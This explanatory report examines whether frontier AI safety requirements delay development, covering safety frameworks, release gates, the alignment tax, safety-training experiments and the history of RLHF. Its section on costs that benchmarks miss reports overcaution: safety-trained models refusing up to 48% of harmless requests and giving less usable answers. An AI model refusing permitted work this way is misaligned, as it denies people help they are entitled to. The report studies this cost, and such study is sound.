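# Evidence on whether safety requirements slow or speed up frontier AI development

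## What counts as a safety requirement, and what counts as slowing down

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 they have published rules about the tests a model must pass and the protections they must have in place before they train it further, use it or sell it. Governments have begun to add their own rules. Some people think every test and safeguard delays development, while others think safety work speeds it up by making models more reliable and useful.

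A safety requirement is a condition, set in advance, that a developer must meet before taking the next step with a model. It differs from a halt that a company calls because something has just gone wrong, although some cases fall between the two. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, drew this distinction when AI companies temporarily changed their pace in the summer of 2026. He told Fortune (2026) that the change was a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

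### The stages of building a model, and the rules at each

A frontier model starts with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict a very large collection of text and other data. Post-training then turns the network into a usable assistant. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. The developer's staff then use the model, often to write code and run experiments for its successor, before the developer releases it to customers.

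Most of the rules are in safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. These frameworks usually set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability (real help to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon, for instance) that trigger required safeguards. METR, an organisation that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, compared the frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting its development. METR also stressed that the policies all differed, some of them greatly.

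A framework can therefore constrain development at any stage. Before pretraining, it typically requires safeguards against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks. It did so because it had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment for those models than it then had (Amodei 2026).

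During post-training, a developer can set an evaluation gate, a test or review that it must finish before the model moves on. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Capability thresholds can also trigger requirements during development. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs safeguards while it is still being developed, whereas the lower "High" threshold mainly restricts deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, gave two reasons for tightening safeguards, one of which was preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattack skills.

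Gates before internal use are newer and can be short. Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a public safety report) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes a 24-hour alignment review, the first the company had arranged, before staff could use an early version widely. A waiting period, which also applies at this stage, is a fixed time after training during which the developer may not use a new model to improve later ones. Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days and committed Anthropic to 14 days as an experiment.

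At release, the requirements are mostly safeguards against misuse, such as filters that block dangerous answers. All twelve frameworks that METR compared include such safeguards.

Laws apply across the stages of a model's development and use. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and to review their risk assessments when they decide to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. This makes a voluntary commitment legally binding, but the developer still decides much of what the framework contains. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears broader, because companies that sign it may proceed with development, sale or use only if they judge the model's systemic risks acceptable. Voluntary practices and legal requirements overlap so much that OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, its Frontier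 Governance Framework, to explain how its existing practices correspond to both sets of rules.

### Three dates that a rule can move

"Slower" can mean that any of three dates comes later. The release date is when customers or the public can use a model. A company's capability date is when it first has a model of a given ability, released or not. The industry's capability date is when any developer first has such a model.

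Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, but the system card did not appear until 7 April. Even then, only a small group of partners got access, for defensive cybersecurity work. Anyone who dated the model's abilities from its release would have been at least six weeks late. Anthropic noted that its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it to withhold the model from general sale, so the episode does not show a rule restricting the release.

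A better example of a rule that changed only availability is the US government's order of 12 June 2026, which required Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, over a technique for getting round their safeguards. Anthropic had launched the models three days earlier (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). To be certain of complying, it switched both off for every customer worldwide (Siddiqui, 2026, *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI models*). Because the models already existed, the order could not change when Anthropic, or the industry, had first reached that level of ability.

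The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, which may delay later models if researchers lose a tool they use every day. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period can delay later capabilities in the same way without delaying a new model's release. As worded, it lets the company sell the model on the first day and restricts only its use in research on more capable successors.

The industry's capability date is the earliest date on which any developer reaches that capability, so a delay at one company can't easily change it. Suppose company A would reach some ability on 1 March and company B on 21 March. A rule that delays A by 60 days pushes A back to 30 April, but the industry's date slips only 20 days, to 21 March. If the rule binds B instead, the industry's date does not move. This example assumes that neither company reacts to the other, which is a large assumption. Amodei wrote that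 American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a 20-day gap is realistic.

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, comes close to this industry-wide sense when it defines pacing the frontier as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a jurisdiction. The 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) were also worried about the pace of the whole industry. They wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to pace progress across the frontier.

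### The alignment tax

Before there were any safety frameworks, researchers used the term "alignment tax", or "safety tax", for the extra cost of an aligned AI system (one that does what people intend) compared with an unaligned one. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as any other, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. At the maximum tax, aligning the system destroys all of its performance.

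Jan Leike, who was then leading alignment research at OpenAI, divided the tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022).

A performance tax is a loss of ability, measured by how much lower the aligned model scores than the unaligned model on some task. Leike preferred to express it as the extra computing needed to recover the lost score. If the aligned model has to produce two answers every time and keep the better one, it uses twice the computing, a tax of 100%. For a model that needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike put the tax at 40%, but by the same accounting it should be 30%, since only three of the four answers are extra. The tax can be negative when safety training makes a model more capable, and experiments have found both positive and negative taxes.

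A development tax consists of effort and money, such as researchers' time, computing, and payments to the people who rate the model's answers. Leike roughly guessed that the tax for InstructGPT, the version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, was 5 to 20% of GPT-3's development cost. Most of that did not depend on the size of the model, so the same work would be a smaller share of a larger model's development cost.

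The time-to-deployment tax is the number of days it takes to turn a pretrained model into one that is aligned well enough to release. At OpenAI, this work took seven sequential steps, from collecting prompts to a final evaluation by human raters, and each step needed debugging. The process took about nine months the first time, with GPT-3. By late 2022, OpenAI could reuse data and code, and the process took about three months. Leike warned against extrapolating from this improvement because more capable models will eventually need new alignment techniques, which will require new infrastructure.

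Only the last of these taxes is measured in days, and it delays one company's release. The other two cause delays indirectly. A company with enough money can cover a development tax by hiring and lose no time. A performance tax postpones a capability date if the company needs another round of training to recover the lost ability. Leike's three months were also not all spent on safety in the narrow sense. The same training made the model follow instructions, and most of OpenAI's customers preferred the result to a model of similar size without that training. A company with no interest in safety would have spent much of that time anyway.

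### When testing time becomes delay

Thirty days of testing do not necessarily delay anything by thirty days. Project planners speak of the critical path, the longest chain of tasks that have to follow one another. Only work on that chain moves the finish date. Suppose a company has a trained model and needs 45 days to prepare its servers, build the product and write documentation, and suppose that safety testing can run alongside. Then:

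delay = max(0, testing time − other work)

If testing runs alongside other release work that takes 45 days, 60 days of testing delays the release by 15 days. Cutting the testing to 45 days would remove that delay. Cutting it further, to 30 days, would not bring the release forward any more because the other work would still be unfinished.

The formula assumes that all testing can happen in parallel, but some cannot, because a developer has to check the version it will release. Anthropic evaluates several snapshots of a model during training and bases its final judgement on both the release candidates and the earlier trend. If 10 of the 30 days of testing must wait for the finished model, the release slips by 10 days, even though the other 20 add no delay. A review that blocks all further work adds its full length, so a 24-hour review before internal use delays that use by a day. A failed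 test adds the time needed to repair the model and test it again, which can't be scheduled in advance.

The same reasoning applies to milestones further off. The pass-through of a requirement is the number of days a later milestone slips for each day the requirement adds to one stage. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, a pass-through of about 0.05 to 0.07. The pass-through is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Lifland thought the estimate was a little low.

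### The missing counterfactual

Nobody can observe when a model would have been released without a rule, so the rule's effect on the release date can't be measured directly. Medical researchers get around this problem by giving a treatment to randomly chosen patients and withholding it from the rest. No such comparison exists for frontier AI because there are few companies, nearly all the leading ones have safety frameworks, and each wrote its own. A company can also choose rules it expects to meet on time, so a short delay may mean only that the rule was mild.

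The effect of safeguards is hard to isolate by comparing companies, because the companies also differ in other ways. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and the competitors were more widely adopted. Leike used the case to illustrate a performance tax, but added that it was "only correlation", since the products differed in several other ways.

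Comparing one company before and after a rule is also unreliable. Anthropic adopted a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, improved on earlier ones by more than the previous trend would predict. The policy cannot plausibly explain that improvement, because it arrived in the same month that staff began to use the model. In less obvious cases, chips and training methods still improve every year, so a jump in ability with other causes can hide a two-week delay from a rule. Companies also tighten their rules because a model has turned out to be unexpectedly capable, as OpenAI did with Astra, so strict rules and fast progress will tend to appear together whether the rules slow development or speed it up.

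This problem affects some kinds of evidence more than others. The available kinds of evidence appear below roughly in order, from strongest to weakest for showing cause and effect.

1. Controlled experiments compare the same model with and without safety training. They can establish a performance tax, but they measure scores and leave the calendar out.
2. Dated stops, such as pauses and government orders, show which activity halted and for how long. An order from outside is the better test, because the company did not choose the moment. Either way the length of the stop is only a starting point for estimating the delay to later models.
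3. Studies of regulation in other industries can draw on many firms and sometimes on a real comparison group. The doubt is whether a finding about medicines or power stations carries over to software that its makers replace every few months.
4. Release dates, testing times and capability trends can show whether a large slowdown is visible at all. They cannot separate a small one from the other things that changed.
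5. Companies' own accounts come from the people who know the schedule, and who have reasons to seem careful to regulators and quick to investors. An admission that hurts the company deserves more weight than one that flatters it.
6. Forecasting models come last on cause and effect, yet they are the only source that puts a number on the industry's future capability dates. Their answers depend on the assumptions and on the milestone. If developers kept to a 14-day waiting period throughout the automation of AI research, Lifland would expect full automation of that research about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, also used the AI Futures Project's model, took superintelligence as the milestone, and got 37 days.

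## The performance cost of safety training

The performance tax is the easiest of Leike's three alignment taxes to study by experiment, because a researcher can test a model before and after safety training.

### Measuring the tax

Most researchers measure ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax as a subtraction:

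tax = benchmark score before safety training − benchmark score after it

A negative tax means that performance improved. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same subtraction but counts any gain as a tax of zero. The average tax over many experiments can then never be negative, no matter how often safety training helps, so keeping the negative values suits the question here better.

The measured effect of safety training on performance depends heavily on which model is used as the baseline. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a chat model that averaged 40.76 on three tests of mathematics and science. Other researchers had trained it to reason at length before answering, which raised the average to 63.40. Huang and colleagues then gave the reasoning model safety training, and the average fell to 56.31. That is 7.09 points below the reasoning model but 15.55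 points above the original chat model. The 7.09-point drop is the right measure of the effect of safety training, since nothing else changed between those two measurements.

Many experiments start from an "Instruct" model, which its developer has already trained to follow instructions and to refuse some harmful requests. These experiments measure the performance lost to additional safety training and miss any loss from the first round.

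The choice of benchmark matters just as much. Sun, Zhang and colleagues put Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct through two stages of safety training. The model lost 24 points on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and 2 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. It gained 4 points on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, but the gain is probably noise, because its scores before and after (22.9% and 26.9%) are both close to the 25% or so expected from guessing on four-option questions.

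Small differences in benchmark scores generally deserve little weight, so a reported drop of one or two points after safety training may not reflect any real loss in performance. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) describes a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which had high or very high saturation, meaning that the best models' scores were too close together to distinguish the models well. It also cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

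### The first results

OpenAI trained InstructGPT by rewarding it for answers that people preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that this training lowered the model's scores below GPT-3's on two tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), a test of common sense (HellaSwag) and translation from French to English. Mixing some of the original pretraining data back into the training reversed much of the decline. The model then beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed on the other three.

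Even with the extra data, this stage was cheap next to pretraining. For the largest model it took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, against 3,640 for GPT-3 itself, which is under 2%. (One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does a million billion operations a second.)

A month later, Bai and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic reported in *Training a helpful and harmless assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback* that the effect of safety training on performance depended on the size of the model. They trained models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. The small models did worse after training on a wide range of tests. The two largest, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, did better than before on questions posed without worked examples, and about as well as before when the prompt included examples.

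Bai and colleagues trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together, so their result doesn't show that safety training alone makes large models more capable. A raw pretrained model often fails a question because it doesn't treat it as something to answer. Helpfulness training fixes this, and the improvement may have hidden a smaller loss from the harmlessness training.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss of general performance that safety training "will inevitably" cause, but Bai's two largest models are counterexamples. The survey also reports that Lin and colleagues found that human-feedback training reduced scores in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy they tried was model merging, which averages the model's weights from before and after the training.

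### Reasoning models

The largest performance losses in recent work come from reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Huang and colleagues trained a reasoning model, s1.1-32B, for five passes on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. They tried two sets of refusals. In SafeChain, the model reasons at length about the request before refusing, while in DirectRefusal it writes only one short stock thought first.

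SafeChain cut the share of harmful answers from 60.4% to 30.8% and lowered the reasoning average by 7.09 points. DirectRefusal cut harmful answers to 0.8%, but the reasoning average fell from 63.40 to 32.49, which is lower than the chat model scored before it was trained to reason.

Results were mixed for two other reasoning models built on the same chat model. One that had learned from DeepSeek's R1 lost only 1 point on GPQA with SafeChain, perhaps because a larger model from the same family wrote the SafeChain answers, so they resembled the smaller model's own. Its share of harmful answers also fell less, from 50.7% to 42.1%. The other, LIMO32B, lost 8 points on GPQA, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

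These experiments probably exaggerate how much performance a careful developer would lose. The safety stage came last and contained only refusals, so it did nothing to maintain the model's reasoning ability. Each run took 15 minutes or less on eight graphics processors. One of the three tests, AIME24, has only 30 problems, so SafeChain's 10-point loss there represents three more wrong answers.

### A geometric account

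*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) offers a geometric explanation of why training a model to refuse requests could make it worse at mathematics. As a model works, its internal state is a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and each capability to another. Moving the state along a direction increases the corresponding quality.

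Safety training then amounts to a push of limited length, B. The safety gain, ΔS, is the distance the push travels along the safety direction, and the capability change, ΔC, is the distance it travels along the capability direction. If the angle between the two directions is α, the greatest safety gain available for a given change in capability is:

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

At 0° the formula reduces to ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together. At 90° a developer can put all its effort into safety without changing capability. At 180° the formula becomes ΔS = −ΔC, so each unit of safety gained reduces capability by one unit.

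Young's text, however, describes the first case, an angle near 0°, as the hard problem, in which any gain in safety brings a nearly equal loss of capability. The formula gives that result only near 180°. The confusion probably comes from what Young calls the tax rate, which for a single capability is the square of cos α. Squaring removes the minus sign, so the rate is the same whether the two directions agree or conflict. The table shows the calculation for a push of length 1.

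| Angle between safety and capability | Capability change if the developer trains for safety alone | Safety gain if capability must stay fixed | Young's tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | +1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 60° | +0.50 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 90° | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 120° | −0.50 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 180° | −1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The tax rate measures how entangled the two qualities are. Determining whether that entanglement reduces performance also requires the sign of cos α.

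In the 120° row, a developer who trains for safety alone gets the full safety gain but loses half that amount in capability. A developer who accepts no capability loss can still get 87% of the safety gain. Unless safety and capability conflict almost completely, developers can avoid most of the capability loss.

Young also predicts that some of the overlap between safety and capability will shrink as models get wider, because it arises from packing many concepts into a limited space. Overlap that comes from the subject itself would remain in bigger models, since the same chemistry helps both a student and someone who wants to make a dangerous compound. The prediction fits Bai's finding that small models lost the most, but Young ran no experiments, and the linear approximation holds only for small changes to a model.

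### Methods that shrink the tax

Several groups have based training methods on this kind of geometry, using gradients. A gradient is the direction of change in a model's weights that improves an objective fastest. Sun, Liu and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, a safety training step reduces reasoning ability only when the safety and reasoning gradients point more than 90° apart. This agrees with the formula above, including its sign. Their method removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient and keeps the rest.

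Sun, Zhang and colleagues use a blunter version, orthogonal gradient projection. They estimate the directions that matter for general ability from a small sample of general tasks, then remove every part of the safety gradient along them, including any part that would have helped. Ordinary two-stage safety training lowered the IFEval score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 64.33 to 51.94; with the projection, the model scored 63.96. On MMLU, the model started at 73.50 and scored slightly lower with the projection (70.64) than with ordinary training (72.14). The "average gain" of 42.74% that the paper highlights includes the safety tests, so it doesn't measure the loss of general ability.

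The projection also lengthens training, which in one comparison took 2 hours 56 minutes with it and 1 hour 49 minutes without. Training with general data mixed in, the remedy OpenAI used for InstructGPT, took 4 hours 5 minutes. In Leike's terms, both remedies replace some of the performance tax with a development tax, though at this scale they add an hour or two.

In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) go further in protecting existing abilities. They run 1,000 ordinary examples of mathematics, code and common-sense questions through the model and record the signals that reach each layer. They then allow only weight changes that leave each layer's response to these signals almost unchanged.

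The comparison of the null-space method with eight established methods is useful because it reports both safety and ability. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, six of the eight kept the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, within a point of its starting value of 74.80. But those six did little to improve safety. Harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, succeeded 11 to 19% of the time, compared with 14% for the original model. The only established method that reduced this figure to about 0.5% also cut the MATH score to 37.15. The null-space method reached 0.5% with a MATH score of 75.05. Its worst loss in the study was about 3 points, on a test of following instructions with a Llama model.

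Another approach trains the model on answers it writes itself. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) have the model answer a harmful question. A frozen copy of the same model, instructed to be safe, then assigns its own probabilities to each next word of that answer, and training moves the first model's probabilities towards those. The two sets of probabilities differ mostly in the first ten or so words, which determine whether the model complies, so training leaves most of its other behaviour unchanged.

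Fu and colleagues measured how safety training changed five models' average scores on five tests of mathematics, science and programming. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, fell from 51.72 to 47.98, two others lost 0.3 and 1.2 points, and two gained. Qwen3-8B rose from 84.04 to 86.58 while its harmful answers fell from 27% to 2%. Its whole gain came from the two programming tests, and its other three scores fell slightly. Better safety is unlikely to have caused the gain, because a much weaker safety method raised the score on one of those programming tests by nearly as much, from 82.93 to 92.68.

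The *SAVeR²* results are mixed, although Sun, Liu and colleagues present their method as eliminating the tax. Their 1.5-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models finished slightly above where they started, but their 7-billion-parameter model finished 0.7 points below and lost 6 points on a programming test. All of these runs also included reasoning problems in the training. When the researchers left those out of the 7-billion-parameter run, its mathematics and programming scores dropped by 2 to 4 points, so ordinary practice at reasoning may account for some of the gains.

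*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one of the simpler methods, which keeps the parameters most important for reasoning frozen during safety training.

### Safety data in pretraining

All of these methods try to change a finished model without degrading it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, instead teach safety during pretraining. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the training text, in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and behave well. On a set of invented dilemmas, the share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the share was 34% without the documents and 9% with them.

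The average score on seven capability benchmarks fell from 0.49 to 0.45 when the researchers added the documents throughout pretraining, and to 0.47 when they added them only in the last tenth of pretraining or later. Some individual changes were larger, including an 11-point drop on a test of simple science questions when the documents were added throughout. Training each model took about 20,000 GPU-hours, so the researchers couldn't repeat the runs to see how much the scores vary by chance. A loss of 2 points could easily fall within that variation. Adding the documents late is more relevant to development speed, because a developer can do it with an existing model without starting pretraining again.

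### Costs that capability benchmarks miss

Safety training can make a model less useful without lowering its benchmark scores, for example by making it refuse harmless requests. Qwen3-1.7B gained half a point on reasoning under Fu and colleagues' method, but its refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 0.2% to about 12%. In the *SAVeR²* experiments, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 5% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests before safety training and 48% after. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced the rate to 22%.

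Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, looked for subtler losses and asked whether these affect speakers of different languages equally. They copied four open models with 27 to 72 billion parameters and removed each copy's tendency to refuse. A separate AI judge compared the two versions' answers to harmless questions that sound sensitive. They measured the loss as the share of comparisons that the copy without refusals won.

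In most cases the performance loss was larger in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai than in English. Qwen3-32B was the exception, at 57.4% in English and an average of 47.9% in the other languages. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to safety training that often failed to take effect outside English, which also left speakers of other languages less protected. On two of the three question sets, the safety-trained models refused hardly more often than the copies, but lost to them because their answers contained less usable detail.

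Removing refusals from a finished model might damage it in other ways, so Yoon and colleagues also trained two versions of a smaller Qwen3 model, identical except that a quarter of one version's training data was English safety data. The performance loss was again largest in English, at 57.9% against an average of 41.6% in other languages. This supports the finding for Qwen3 but does not confirm the more common pattern in the other three models.

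### What developers report about their own models

Outsiders can't repeat most of these experiments on the leading commercial models, because the developers keep the weights and the safety data private. The few before-and-after comparisons that developers have published suggest that safety training has small effects on ability.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after human-feedback training. On the multiple-choice parts of a large set of exams, the model averaged 73.7% before the training and 74.0% after. The training damaged the model's calibration, which is how well its stated confidence matches its chance of being right. As with Bai's models, the training combined helpfulness and safety, so the overall result could hide a small loss from the safety part.

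DeepSeek, a Chinese company, gave its R1 reasoning model a final stage of training meant to improve helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together. Its report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes one clear drop in performance. R1 scored 63.7% on a Chinese test of factual questions, below the 68.0% of the company's earlier V3 model, and DeepSeek wrote that R1 would have scored above 70% without the safety training. The company attributed the difference mainly to refusals, so R1 may still have been able to answer many of the questions.

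Because R1's weights are public, Sun, Liu and colleagues could give the full 671-billion-parameter model further safety training, using 1,024 chips. Its MMLU score fell from 86.63 to 85.29. They reported no other capability test for that model, so the training's effect on mathematics or programming is unknown. Still, this is the outside experiment closest to frontier scale, and the loss is a small fraction of what Huang and colleagues found.

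### From lower scores to slower development

A loss of points becomes a delay only if the developer has to wait for progress elsewhere to make it up. In that case:

delay = tax in points ÷ points gained per day

Suppose the best scores on some benchmark rise by 20 points a year. The 1.34-point loss on R1 would then equal about 24 days of progress, SafeChain's 7.09 points about four months, and DirectRefusal's 30.91 points about a year and a half. The 20-point rate is invented, but it matters less here than the choice of experiment, which changes the answer more than twentyfold. DirectRefusal is also a poor guide to practice, since no company would sell a reasoning model that had lost half its ability to reason when less damaging methods exist.

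Even the lower figures probably overstate the delay. When safety training happens in post-training, the developer still has the earlier version of the model, so it has already reached that version's level of capability. The performance loss affects the model that customers get, and it doesn't have to carry over to the next generation, which usually starts from a new round of pretraining.

If a rule requires safety training before the company's own staff may use a model, researchers would write code and run experiments with the weaker version, and a loss in programming ability could slow work on its successor. Refusals could matter more than lower benchmark scores, particularly in security or biology, where legitimate research looks most like misuse. Young's argument about chemistry suggests that the performance loss is also hardest to remove in these subjects, and it would barely show up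 in general tests such as MMLU.

It is also hard to say how much of the performance loss from safety training is due to safety requirements, because companies would do some of that training anyway for commercial reasons. Many of the safeguards that frameworks require, such as misuse filters, don't change the model's weights but do make it more expensive to run.

Most of the experiments used open models with fewer than 40 billion parameters and public collections of harmful questions. They help explain how safety training reduces performance, but they are less useful for estimating the size of the loss at a company with its own data and months to tune the training mixture. A developer could measure the effect more directly by giving some of its researchers the model from before safety training and others the finished model, then timing their work.

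## The claim that safety research makes AI development faster

Some techniques that researchers developed to make AI safer have also made it more useful, and companies now use them to make money. This has led to an argument that safety requirements need not slow development at all. It has four steps:

1. Researchers developed a technique to make AI safer.
2. The technique also made models more capable or more useful.
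3. Companies adopted it because it was profitable.
4. Requiring safety work therefore need not slow development, and may speed it up.

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI used to train InstructGPT. The first three steps are largely true of RLHF. The fourth doesn't follow from them, because it holds only if requirements lead companies to find or adopt techniques they would otherwise have missed. People often confuse this with two other claims, that the technique helps capability and that nobody would have found it without a concern for safety. There is good evidence that RLHF made models more useful. Whether it would have arrived much later without safety researchers is disputed, and there is almost no evidence that requirements produce such techniques.

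### The case for a negative alignment tax

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, begins with a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also advance capabilities. About 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. The respondents had expected their colleagues to be more hostile to capabilities work than the survey found.

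These answers provide little evidence about speed, because both statements are extreme. "Some probability" includes a tiny one, and two goals are mutually exclusive only if nobody can pursue both. A researcher who thinks safety work usually slows development a great deal could reject both statements.

The post's better evidence is about models such as GPT-4, which is both more useful and better aligned than the pretrained model underneath it. The leading companies all use RLHF, probably more for competitive reasons than out of concern about catastrophe. The post also cites OpenAI's reasoning model o1 as evidence that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning improves both safety and ability, although OpenAI had not said publicly whether it trained o1 that way. The post calls its thesis speculative. It asks researchers and start-up founders to look for more techniques of this kind but doesn't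 ask for rules, so the fourth step above goes further than the post does.

One commenter on the post objected that RLHF trains for helpfulness and harmlessness together, so the gain may come from the helpfulness training alone. The same problem affects Anthropic's 2022 results. The commenter expected a model whose raters ignored harmlessness to be more capable, if anything. The writers replied that RLHF accounts for much of the difference between GPT-4 and its base model, and that this difference goes far beyond a few refusals.

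Both sides may be right, because they use "alignment" differently. If the term includes following instructions, alignment makes a model more useful almost by definition. If it means only harmlessness, these examples don't show a gain, and Huang and colleagues measured a loss in reasoning ability.

Another commenter pointed out that a company could spend the same money on something else. Suppose a safety technique costs $10 million and raises a model's score by two points, while other research at the same price would have raised it by five. The model ends up three points below where it could have been. By this standard, a technique has a negative tax only if it beats the best alternative use of the money. The post's writers replied that some alignment techniques might do so for certain capabilities.

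### From a safety project to a product

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that measures how well the model did. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but nobody knows how to write a formula that measures how well a table has been cleaned. Christiano, Leike and colleagues avoided this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) by learning the reward from people's choices.

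In their method, a model acts in a simulated world while a person compares pairs of short video clips of its behaviour and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score, r. The scores translate into a probability:

P(person prefers clip 1) = e^r₁ ÷ (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

If clip 1 scores 2 and clip 2 scores 1, the reward model predicts that the person will choose clip 1 about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to fit people's choices, and the first model then learns to behave in ways that score highly. Contractors took three to five seconds over a typical comparison. With about an hour of feedback, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task they had no obvious formula for.

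OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) introduced the work as a step towards safe AI systems and credited DeepMind's safety team as a partner. Paul Christiano later wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that he had wanted to show that training on expensive human judgements could work. The more ambitious safety methods he had in mind all relied on such judgements too, and most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought that training on them was impractical.

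OpenAI completed its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced that InstructGPT had become the default model for developers using the company's systems. This was the first time the company had applied its alignment research to a product. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI's explanation was that the training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to reach through prompts.

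ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. One participant in the discussion of Christiano's post guessed that RLHF improves a model's good answers only modestly compared with simpler training, but does more to prevent bad ones. The participant also thought that companies decide whether to launch a product largely on how well they can prevent bad answers. If so, the safety benefit helped make chat assistants saleable.

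### How much time did it save?

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) expressed the benefit of such techniques as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. They used published results to estimate InstructGPT's gain at more than 3,900 for following instructions and more than 130 on some other language tests. Many tests showed no gain.

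If the computing used for leading models grew fourfold a year, a 3,900-fold gain would be worth almost six years of growth, but the gain covers only some tasks and is measured against a GPT-3 with no instruction training. Without RLHF, OpenAI would have used another method. The gain also includes the benefit of the first stage of InstructGPT's training, in which the model imitated answers written by people. Two other projects, FLAN and T0, had trained models to follow instructions using academic datasets, although OpenAI's raters preferred InstructGPT's answers.

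Christiano's estimate of the time saved is far smaller. In a footnote to his post, he "wildly" guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period. He thought it might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. Both cover only his own contribution, so the effect of RLHF as a whole could be much larger.

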